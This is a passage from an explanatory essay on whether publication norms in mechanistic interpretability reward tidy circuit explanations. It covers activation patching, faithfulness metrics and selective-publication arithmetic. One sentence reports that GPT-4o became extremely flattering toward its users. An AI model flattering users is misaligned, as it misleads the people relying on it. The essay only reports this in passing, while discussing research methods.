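# How publication and peer review favour clean explanations in interpretability research

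## Circuit claims and the places where they are published

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial-intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a language model until it predicts text well. Because nobody wrote the rules the model follows, researchers have to work out what those numbers do. In a typical paper, they pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, identify the parts of the network that produce it, and give each part a role.

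Critics, including some interpretability researchers, worry that conferences, reviewers and research blogs favour tidy, complete explanations while messy and failed attempts go unpublished, making networks look easier to understand than they are. To judge this complaint, readers need to know what a circuit claim is and where such claims appear.

### Circuits and activation patching

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model processes the text through layers with two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information at each position. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. A circuit is a subset of these components, with the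 connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

Researchers usually find circuits with activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Patching only traces the difference between the two prompts, so it never reveals components that treat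 both alike, such as those that register that the sentence is in English.

The direction of the patch also affects which components a researcher finds. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way shows which are necessary to keep it. The two sets can differ. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, breaking one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who only breaks components one at a time will miss both. If the behaviour needs both heads at once, a researcher who only restores components one at a time will also miss both.

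### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it by switching off the rest of the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three tests for circuits while studying how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, picks the right name to end a sentence. Later circuit papers still use versions of these tests. The tests use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, averaged over many prompts. F(M) is its value in the full model M, and F(C) is its value when the researcher replaces the output of everything outside the circuit C with a neutral stand-in.

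- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness** asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Take any subset K of the circuit's parts and remove it from both the circuit and the full model. The two should still behave alike, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K.
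- **Minimality** asks whether the circuit contains anything it does not need. For each part v there should be some set K of other parts such that, with K already gone, removing v as well changes the circuit's score a lot.

Faithfulness is by far the easiest of these to measure because it takes only one comparison. A full check of completeness has to test every subset of the circuit, and even a circuit with 12 parts has 4,096 subsets. Wang and colleagues could therefore only test a sample of subsets.

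### What a score of 85% means

In an invented example, a researcher gives a model with 144 attention heads a set of prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". The full model's average logit difference between the two words is 4.0. The researcher suspects that 12 heads are responsible for this behaviour and replaces the output of the other 132 with their average output. The logit difference falls to 3.4, which is 85% of the original. Real studies accept circuits at about this level. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), using a related measure, chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

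On these prompts, with this stand-in, 12 heads are enough to produce most of the logit gap between "are" and "is". Logits are logarithmic, so a difference of 4.0 makes "are" about 55 times as probable as "is", and a difference of 3.4 makes it about 30 times as probable. At those averages, the cut-down model still strongly favours the right word.

The 85% faithfulness score does not show that the other 132 heads are idle. Wang and colleagues describe a toy case in which a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task, so finding just one is enough for a high faithfulness score. In the invented model, the researcher could check for this by removing the 12 heads from the full model. If the logit difference only falls from 4.0 to 3.0, other heads can do the job too, and the account is incomplete.

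The average also reveals little about single prompts. The circuit could give 6.0 on half of them and 0.8 on the other half, which would still average 3.4. It would then overshoot the full model on some sentences and barely work on the rest. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined published circuits and found wide variation between prompts even when the averages were respectable.

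The percentage also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the model with all 144 heads replaced still has a logit difference of 1.0, perhaps because "are" is simply the more common continuation. The circuit then accounts for 2.4 of a possible 3.0, or 80%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts this floor before dividing, while the simpler ratio ignores it. The floor can be above zero in practice. In *Query Circuits* (2025), randomly assembled circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on two question-answering benchmarks. A score is therefore much more informative when compared with those of random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones, and the real circuit scored highest every time.

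The percentage also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the original activations. Zeros, averages over another set of sentences, and activations from a different prompt would each have given a different figure. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), using averages from ordinary text turned a margin of +1.13 in favour of the right answer into a negative one, so by that test the named heads preserved none of the model's preference for the right answer. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

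The 85% faithfulness score doesn't test the researcher's explanation of what each head does. The researcher may say that one head finds the plural noun and another carries it forward, but the same set of heads would get the same score under any other description. Support for those roles has to come from separate experiments.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Heads and neurons are awkward units for an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many learned "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers then label each feature based on the text that activates it, such as "French" or "legal language". The rewriting loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites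 a test in which using an SAE with 16 million features reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

An attribution graph is a diagram of features and their influences on one another for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it from a "replacement model", in which features from a relative of the SAE replace the multilayer perceptrons. Their best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. For the prompt under study, they add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly. The mechanisms may still differ, and they test for this by perturbing features in the original model. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph does not show why the model attends where it does. The full graph is far too big to read, so they prune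 it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand into a simplified graph.

### Two communities with different outlets

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) compares two histories of research on language models' internals. The older one began in natural-language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about linguistic structure. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on such analyses, began in 2018, and ACL, the field's main conference, added an interpretability track in 2020.

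The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from computer vision. Chris Olah coined it for the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, a web journal. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier. Many researchers had come to distrust those maps. Members of the group moved to Anthropic, started the Transformer Circuits Thread there, and turned to language models in 2021. NLP researchers had already been working on the interpretability of language models for years.

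The two groups had little contact at first. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival and that understanding models might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (two linked discussion sites), on Discord and Slack, and at invite-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. When their papers started appearing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe document those complaints mainly with tweets, which shows that there was friction but not how common it was.

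The gap has since narrowed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, appeared in the proceedings of a machine-learning conference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition at the NLP workshop that was based on the benchmark.

The outlets differ a good deal in who checks the work before it appears:

| Outlet | Examples | Outside review before publication |
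|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning conferences | ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML | Yes, by anonymous reviewers |
| Language-processing conferences | ACL, EMNLP | Yes, by anonymous reviewers |
| Workshops | BlackboxNLP, the ICML mechanistic interpretability workshop | Usually, often lighter than at the main conference |
| Journals | Transactions on Machine Learning Research, Computational Linguistics | Yes, by reviewers and an editor |
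| Web journals | Distill, Transformer Circuits Thread | Distill had reviewers; Anthropic publishes the Thread itself |
| Forums | LessWrong, Alignment Forum | No referees; readers comment afterwards |

Distill ran as a peer-reviewed journal, but Saphra and Wiegreffe call its Circuits articles blog posts, so it is hard to tell how much outside scrutiny each article had.

Unreviewed work is a significant part of this literature. Of the three known language-model circuits that Miller and colleagues chose for their case studies, one had appeared at ICLR and the other two in Alignment Forum posts. No referee filtered those posts, so if forum posts turn out to be as tidy as conference papers, authors and readers must be at least partly responsible. A null result (a finding that the expected mechanism or benefit was absent or could not be found) can therefore be public but missing from the conference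 record. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that negative results, critiques and replications already exist in blog posts, Discord servers, Twitter threads and private correspondence, where few people find them and some are at risk of deletion.

### The criticism as three claims

The complaint about clean explanations runs together three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

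1. Reviewers, venues and readers reward clean explanations, meaning accounts in which a few named parts with simple roles appear to produce the whole behaviour.
2. Researchers withhold messy and null findings.
3. As a result, the field's view of how interpretable models are is distorted.

Showing that publication rewards clean explanations requires evidence from reviews, acceptance decisions, prizes or citations, ideally for papers that are equally careful but differ in how neat their results are. A large number of neat papers is not enough. Sharkey and colleagues observe that circuit researchers go through several rounds of guessing and testing, and that papers usually present only the final description. Authors might leave out the earlier rounds because reviewers like it, but page limits and consideration for the reader would have the same effect.

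Finding out whether researchers withhold findings requires a count of what they tried, including projects nobody wrote up. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, is an obvious possible cause of withholding, but not the only one. A failed circuit search is often more ambiguous than a failed drug trial, because the network may have no compact mechanism for the task, the tool may be poor, or the code may have a bug. A careful researcher may hold back the result for that reason. The early worry about dangerous capabilities would also have kept work unpublished, and there is no obvious reason why clean results would have been exempt.

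Distortion is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires measuring what people in the field believe and, independently, how interpretable models are. Experienced readers may already discount what they read. The field's view could also be distorted even if no results were withheld. Sharkey and colleagues use "streetlight interpretability" to describe the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study. They think this gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be, and they add that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. The 29 authors did not measure the effect, but many of them have published circuit work, and their judgement deserves weight as informed opinion. If they are right, publishing every null result on the easy tasks would still leave the field too optimistic.

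## What researchers, reviewers and venues say they reward

Interpretability researchers have written a lot about what their field rewards, in critiques, advice to students and calls for papers. Much of this writing supports the claim that publication favours clean explanations. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, and some defend hand-picked examples as a reasonable starting point for a young science.

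### Cherry-picking and best-case methods

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set out a detailed version of the complaint about cherry-picking. Papers that cherry-pick show examples that worked without saying how they were chosen or how many others failed. Casper accepts that a paper may open with a flattering example to give readers a quick intuition, and admits he has done this himself. He objects to papers that present one selected example after another without a systematic test.

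One of Casper's examples is the 2020 article in which Chris Olah and colleagues set out the circuits programme. They studied an image classifier and presented a few neurons whose connections seem to form a curve detector. Casper thinks this is a great hypothesis. But a large network contains so many possible groups of neurons that some will look orderly by chance, and the article presents a few attractive ones without correcting for how many there were to choose from.

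Casper makes a similar point about feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The cover picture of a 2017 article on the method, also by Olah and colleagues, is full of images that are easy to describe. Casper compared them with images from a deep layer of another classifier, which he found much murkier. He often works with such images and says the murky ones are typical, though he gives no count.

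Casper also argues that if readers accept the best examples as evidence, researchers will improve their methods until the best examples look good. Suppose method A gives a very clear explanation for 5 neurons in 100 and nonsense for the rest, while method B gives a rough but usable one for 60. A looks better in papers that show three chosen neurons each, but B would be much more useful for finding a particular fault in a particular model, and finding faults is what Casper wants interpretability for.

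Casper and colleagues found some evidence that attractive pictures are a poor guide to a method's usefulness. They planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier and tested whether nine image-generating methods helped people identify the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Three of the four feature-visualisation methods did poorly, and even the better methods had success rates below 50% on average. This was a single test of one kind of fault, but the faults were real and the researchers knew the right answers.

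Selection can also happen before the analysis starts. Casper complains that circuit papers did not explain why their authors had picked one task over another. A team could try five behaviours and write up only the one with a tidy solution, and readers would not know. He says only that this could have happened. His criticism is mostly of what the field's standards allow, and he is generous about individual papers. For example, he thinks the later, more detailed work on curve detectors left little room for doubt.

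### A field without a scoreboard

Zach Furman, another researcher, traces the problem to weak statistics, a habit that interpretability took over from the rest of machine learning. Weak statistics do less harm when people build AI models, because they can test an idea against public benchmarks and a bad idea will eventually score poorly. Interpretability researchers have no comparable score to show them that an explanation of a network's internals is wrong. Furman thinks saliency maps, the study of single neurons and SAEs all attracted excitement and then stalled when follow-up work undercut them, although he concedes that this may be a bit harsh.

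His cautionary example comes from neuroscience, where researchers applied the field's standard tools to the 6502, an old microprocessor that engineers fully understand. The analyses produced plausible accounts that did not explain how the chip works.

An obvious remedy is to test interpretability methods on networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Furman likes the idea but sees a trade-off. Researchers who train a network realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but forcing it to learn that algorithm may make it unlike the networks they care about. He would use such tests but rely on them less heavily than model builders rely on their benchmarks.

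Benchmarks could weed out bad interpretability methods but still leave the failures unpublished. The organisers of the 2025 Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP say that negative results are difficult to publish in most fields, and that the near-universal focus on benchmark improvements makes this harder still in NLP. When reviewers value a paper for beating the previous score, they have little reason to accept one that fails to.

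### Nanda on narratives and careers

Neel Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers and is one of the field's main sources of advice for newcomers. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), he tells them to build a paper around a "narrative" of one to three specific claims, backed by rigorous evidence. He reasons that readers rarely take away more than a few sentences, so writers should choose those sentences carefully. A finished project is usually a mess of results, confusions and loose ends, most of which must be cut or moved to an appendix that few people will read. Readers' limited attention therefore pushes writers to tidy up their work before any reviewer sees it.

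Nanda warns against "elegant but false narratives" and the temptation to ignore results that contradict the story. He wants authors to look for flaws in their own argument, disclose how selectively they chose their examples, add some random ones, and track which results came before the hypothesis and which came after. He also thinks mechanistic interpretability papers are especially likely to lack comparisons with strong, simple alternatives.

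He considers negative results on promising hypotheses and careful failed replications very valuable, but says the "revealed preferences of many reviewers and researchers" suggest that others do not. He says this is partly because a project can fail through incompetence or bad luck, so a reader who doesn't know how competent the researchers were can't learn much from the failure. A reviewer could therefore be tougher on null results without preferring tidy stories.

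Nanda calls peer review "notoriously terrible for seeking truth" and says reviewers favour work that feels novel and exciting. As support, he cites an experiment in which NeurIPS 2021 gave some papers to two sets of reviewers and compared their decisions. The experiment measured how consistent reviewers are and didn't test whether they prefer clean explanations, so his claim about what reviewers like rests mainly on experience.

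He advises the people he mentors to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, then package it for a conference near the end. They can undo any changes made for reviewers that noticeably worsened the work before posting the public version. He is an experienced supervisor and evidently expects that pleasing reviewers will sometimes damage a paper, but he doesn't say that the damage usually consists of hiding messy results.

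An older exchange about careers is harder to fit into the complaint that peer review favours clean explanations. In the comments under Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, a reader asks why safety researchers make so little use of academic interpretability. The reply, apparently from Nanda, cites ease of publishing. It says a good PhD supervisor should probably discourage a student, within reason, from choosing a topic that is much harder to publish on, because the supervisor is partly responsible for the student's career. The topic in question was mechanistic interpretability as a whole, which the reply describes as too qualitative for the usual machine-learning format and hard for outsiders to judge. The worry at that time was therefore that conference reviewers would be unenthusiastic about all circuit papers, including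 tidy ones. A researcher facing sceptical reviewers might well have led with the cleanest case available, but that is a guess about motives.

Nanda's list shows what one influential reader admires. He calls the work on curve detectors a gold standard because the researchers wrote the weights of artificial neurons by hand, substituted them into the network and compared the performance. He recommends Wang and colleagues' paper on name completion partly because it shows how researchers can fool themselves. He also includes a paper about an illusion in BERT, an older language model, in which a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning but that meaning changed with the dataset. These choices don't suggest that he prefers neatness to truth. But he tells readers of a well-known paper on induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern) to skim or skip nearly all the rigour,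 which he thinks goes "way overboard". That may be sensible advice for a beginner short of time, though those who follow it will remember the paper's story better than its checks.

In *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a researcher introducing a recorded talk calls the field messy and possibly doomed, then admits to feeling "some implicit social pressure to err towards things being clean, nicely packaged".

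### What the calls for papers invite

ICML's *Paper Writing Best Practices* tells authors to write for readers who will care about the paper, and describes the reviewer's job as modelling the typical reader. On that view, reviewers who like a clear story are doing what the conference asks of them.

Mechanistic interpretability has had its own workshops since 2024, and their organisers have generally been open to awkward results. In the announcement of the first, *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024*, the organisers welcomed negative results, but listed them with software, datasets and position pieces as "less standard submissions".

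For the second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited all papers that "convincingly argue for why they further the field". A null result can meet that standard, though its author has to explain more. A month later, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) highlighted replications and critiques as welcome submissions. It also welcomed papers with inconclusive findings if they clearly documented their strengths and weaknesses, and ruled out any that "downplay or omit significant limitations". Of the workshop's rules, this last one works most directly against over-tidy stories. However, reviewers can only apply it to limitations they can detect, and they can't see a failed attempt that the manuscript leaves out.

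In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML in 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the 2025 workshop drew over 600 people. The organisers invited work at any stage for the 2026 edition because the workshop is non-archival, meaning that it publishes no formal proceedings. This makes it easy for researchers to share unfinished or disappointing projects, but they get less formal credit for doing so.

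The BlackboxNLP workshop has gone further, adding a special track on reproducibility and reliability for 2026. Its Reproducibility Challenge asks teams to retest published methods, and the organisers "explicitly welcome and encourage negative results". They also say the aim is to enrich earlier work rather than to question its validity, so a team that found a published explanation to be wrong might doubt that its result would be welcome.

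NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that reproducibility would become an official conference track that year, open both to studies that confirm earlier results and to studies that fail to. Accepted papers appear in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, not in the NeurIPS proceedings. The track covers only claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. A failed replication of a 2022 circuit paper would therefore be ineligible, as would one of a claim that appeared only on the Alignment Forum.

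These two schemes are for checking published claims. A team whose own search for a circuit failed would fit better at a workshop such as I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which offered an award at ICLR 2025 for "the most surprising negative result". An unsurprising failure, such as a fourth model in which nobody can find a compact circuit, is unlikely to win that award, though it may matter just as much for judging how interpretable networks are.

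The written rules have moved towards accepting null results and replications. Such work may still earn less prestige, and Lan and colleagues describe checking other people's work as low-status in the field.

### The case for striking examples

Olah and Jermyn, at Anthropic, give the fullest defence of hand-picked evidence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that young sciences begin with qualitative discoveries and only later find the right things to measure. For example, biologists had to see cells before they could count white blood cells. They say that interpretability is at that early stage and that its researchers still disagree about basic concepts, such as whether a model has "features" at all.

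Olah and Jermyn are wary of the numbers that critics ask for. A summary statistic discards most of the data, and in a new field nobody knows whether it tracks the property of interest. Some papers define a metric, assert that it captures interpretability and then measure it carefully, with error bars. Olah and Jermyn regard this as imitation rigour. They give an example from their own team's work on a variant of SAE training. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers did not realise they were misleading until they inspected the features by hand.

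They propose replacing statistical significance with "the signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, which must therefore reflect something in the object itself. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. They argue that even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out, the cells would still have been real. They say the same of the weights between curve detectors, which are similar to the example that Casper criticised.

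Olah and Jermyn also limit the argument to structure that comes from the network. Some saliency maps look orderly because they copy the outlines of the input image, so their orderliness is weak evidence about the model. They also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

Olah and Jermyn are right about existence claims, and Casper could agree with them. One well-documented curve circuit proves that such circuits exist, however many failures preceded it. Nanda makes the same exception in his writing advice, where a single trustworthy example is enough for an existence proof. But readers can't assume that the example is typical. The failures matter when estimating how much of a network has a legible structure, just as Hooke's unreported specimens would matter to anyone estimating what share of matter consists of cells. A striking pattern also doesn't establish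 that its explanation is complete. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that one could still argue over how to interpret the curve weights.

### Potts's reply to the sceptics, and to Olah and Jermyn

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) responds to sceptics' claims one at a time. He answers the claim that networks are too complex to explain by arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He also lists improvements that came from interpretability, in reply to the claim that it has produced nothing useful. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for tracing a classifier's decisions to build one of the best image classifiers of the time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs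 for a family of language models.

Practical gains like these give some protection against attractive but false explanations, because a better classifier has to work on images that its designers did not choose. But the list is an incomplete reply to the complaint about publication, because Potts names successes and says he could name many more without saying how many attempts failed. He also concedes that researchers should study problems that matter instead of toy problems chosen to show off a method, and that he still has no success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding any circuit.

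A year later, Potts (2026) replied directly to Olah and Jermyn in *Methodological disaster zone*, which annotates the lyrics of a rap he wrote about the field's quarrels. He sympathises with their wish for free exploration but thinks they overlook a drawback. He argues that benchmarks let an outsider with an odd idea get a hearing by scoring well. Without them, he thinks, attention goes to whatever is fashionable, and popular groups get it whatever they do. He compares this with linguistics, where people joke that Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still a "program" after 30 years.

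Potts's main case is the enthusiasm for SAEs between May 2024 and March 2025. It began when Anthropic demonstrated that amplifying features related to the Golden Gate Bridge made its model Claude bring up the bridge in every answer. Potts objects that Anthropic did not compare this with asking the model to talk about the bridge. His own group later built a benchmark called AxBench, on which SAEs did worse than simple methods at such steering. By his account, most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until influential insiders voiced doubts. A prominent example was DeepMind's publication of null results. Opinion then turned against SAEs with a speed he also finds irrational.

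Potts is hardly neutral. He helped build AxBench, works on a rival family of methods, and describes one of his own remarks about Anthropic as sour grapes. Still, his account is the most concrete description in these sources of a striking demonstration winning support before there was enough evidence. It also suggests that who reports a result can matter more than whether the result is positive, since null results from the right people changed minds very quickly.

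He denies that any of this makes interpretability worse than neighbouring fields. He thinks its researchers fret more about methods than anyone else in AI. When reports suggested that data contamination explained some supposed breakthroughs in post-training (the later stages of training a language model), researchers in that area carried on without declaring a crisis. If he is right, interpretability's poor reputation comes partly from its researchers' willingness to criticise it in public.

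### Clear claims are easier to attack

The narrative style may also improve the research itself, apart from pleasing reviewers. In the *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda says that writing up a project often shows him gaps in it. Compressing it to a few claims forces the author to ask whether each claim could be false even if the evidence is true. Colleagues can criticise a short outline far more easily than eight dense pages. A specific claim also gives later researchers something to refute. Nanda describes how, in one of his own papers, he predicted the algorithm a small network would use before seeing the key evidence, and felt very confident when the evidence seemed to agree. Follow-up work found that the network was doing something else. That mistake would have been harder to find if the paper had offered only a loose collection of observations.

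This is a good argument for clear writing, and it applies equally to a paper that clearly reports a failed search. However, it covers only what the paper includes. A sceptical reader can test the one circuit in a paper, ask for more prompts or rerun the code, but can't know about other behaviours the team may have tried first and dropped.

### Stated norms and unreported attempts

Together, these statements are decent evidence of norms. Authors, supervisors and organisers describe a pull towards tidy stories, and several are describing their own behaviour. The statements are much weaker evidence of how individual reviewers decide. The reviews that conferences such as ICLR make public would be a better source, but even those only cover submitted work. Nobody can work out from advice, complaints or calls for papers how many circuit searches researchers abandoned, or why.

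## How selective publication would change the picture

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the abandoned circuit searches could matter. Suppose a share p of all attempts to explain a behaviour gives a clean explanation. Researchers publish a share c of the clean results and a share m of the messy ones. The clean share of the literature is then

pc / (pc + (1 − p)m)

The numerator is the clean results readers see, and the denominator is all the results they see. If c equals m, the formula reduces to p and the literature is a fair sample of the attempts. If c is larger than m, the literature looks cleaner than the attempts behind it. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, use an expression of this form to model how scientific claims come to count as facts. They note that only the ratio of the two rates matters, so publishing 90%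 of clean results and 10% of the rest distorts the picture as much as publishing 9% and 1%.

### Two hundred behaviours

In an invented example, researchers study 200 behaviours and find a clean explanation for 25% of them, which gives 50 clean results and 150 messy ones. They publish 90% of the clean results and 10% of the messy ones, or 45 and 15. Someone who reads all 60 papers finds a clean explanation in 75% of them and may conclude that 75% of behaviours have one, when the real figure is 25% and every paper is accurate.

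Put as odds, the attempts were 1 to 3 in favour of clean, and the ninefold gap in publication rates turned that into 3 to 1. Running the sum backwards shows how little the literature reveals on its own. Each row below would produce a literature that is 75% clean:

| How much likelier a clean result is to appear than a messy one | Share of attempts that gave a clean explanation |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 75% |
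| 3 times | 50% |
| 9 times | 25% |
| 27 times | 10% |

The formula also doesn't distinguish selection by reviewers from selection by researchers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of their null results. Suppose interpretability researchers did the same but wrote up every clean result, and reviewers accepted 30% of both kinds. Then c would be 30% and m would be 10%, so clean results would be three times as likely to be published, even though reviewers had no preference for them.

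### Adding analytic flexibility

So far every clean explanation has been correct. But researchers choose the prompts, metric, cut-off and substitute activations, and more than one choice may be defensible. This analytic flexibility lets them reach different results from the same data. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), for example, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with resampled ones.

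Suppose that in the invented example such choices make 15 of the 150 messy cases look clean. Researchers publish 90% of these too, which adds an average of 13.5 spurious explanations to the 45 real ones. They publish 10% of the remaining 135 messy results, which adds another 13.5. Of the 72 published results, 58.5 (81%) now look clean, and 23% of those are spurious.

Publishing everything would lower the share of published explanations that look clean from 81% to 32.5%. Spurious explanations would still make up 15 of the 65 that look clean, or 23%. This proportion doesn't depend on the publication rate, because genuine and spurious explanations look alike and are therefore published equally often.

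The 23% agrees with a formula from medical statistics. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) defined bias, u, as the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. In a reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) showed that as chance errors shrink, the share of findings that are true approaches 1 − u/(R + u), where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses under test. With R = 50/150 and u = 15/150, 77% of findings are true and 23% are false. The 2005 article gave artificial-intelligence methods as an example of analysis that is still experimental and where researchers report only the "best" results.

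Making null results somewhat easier to publish may not improve researchers' methods either. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* describes a simulation in which laboratories compete for funding. Under two of its funding schemes, false discoveries fell only when negative results were published nearly as often as positive ones. Otherwise, laboratories more prone to false positives kept their advantage over rigorous ones.

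### Antidepressant trials

In medicine, a registry sometimes makes it possible to count unpublished trials as well as published ones. Companies must register any trial they plan to use to seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so failed trials stay visible even if no journal publishes them. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) followed 105 antidepressant trials. The FDA judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with 25 of the others.

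That selection alone would have made 52 of the 77 published trials (68%) positive. But ten negative trials were published as positive, because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones. Readers saw 62 positive trials out of 77, or 81%, when the true share was about half. Drug companies have financial motives that few circuit researchers share, so we can't assume these rates hold for interpretability.

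Nissen and colleagues model how such a literature affects readers who don't correct for selective publication. In one of their examples, a claim is false, but each test has a 20% chance of supporting it by mistake, and a negative result is a tenth as likely to be published as a positive one. About 71% of the published tests then support the claim, which is more than the 60% of all tests that would support it if it were true. In the model, the community is likely to accept the false claim as fact, despite initially giving it only a 10% chance of being true.

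### Why the number of candidate circuits matters

The more explanations a researcher tries, the likelier it is that a wrong one will pass. There are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose 12 attention heads from 144. Suppose each wrong choice has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing the test. If the chances are independent, a researcher who tries 100 wrong circuits has about a 10% chance of at least one false pass. After 1,000 the chance is 63%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%. Real circuits overlap, so their chances aren't independent, and nobody picks heads blindly. But an automated search selects candidates that score well, which makes it more important to test the best one on new prompts. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, warn that in machine learning generally, false positives are almost certain when the search space is large enough.

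A large network can also contain many circuits that pass because they do reproduce the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had on average more than 500 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. They also caution that toy networks differ drastically from language models.

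Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that structurally different circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were functionally interchangeable, so a long list of circuits may describe one mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Researchers who study only confident answers will therefore find fewer alternative circuits.

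### Four types of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper distinguishes four ways an interpretability finding can go wrong.

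Estimation error occurs when a result depends on accidents such as the random seed or the choice of dataset, or when the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them. The salmon result was an error of this type, which standard statistics can deal with.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If thousands of components each contribute a little to a behaviour, no 12-head circuit will reproduce it well. Selective publication hides misspecification more than the other failures because an honest report of it would be messy. The paper recommends that researchers report how much error remains in their best explanation.

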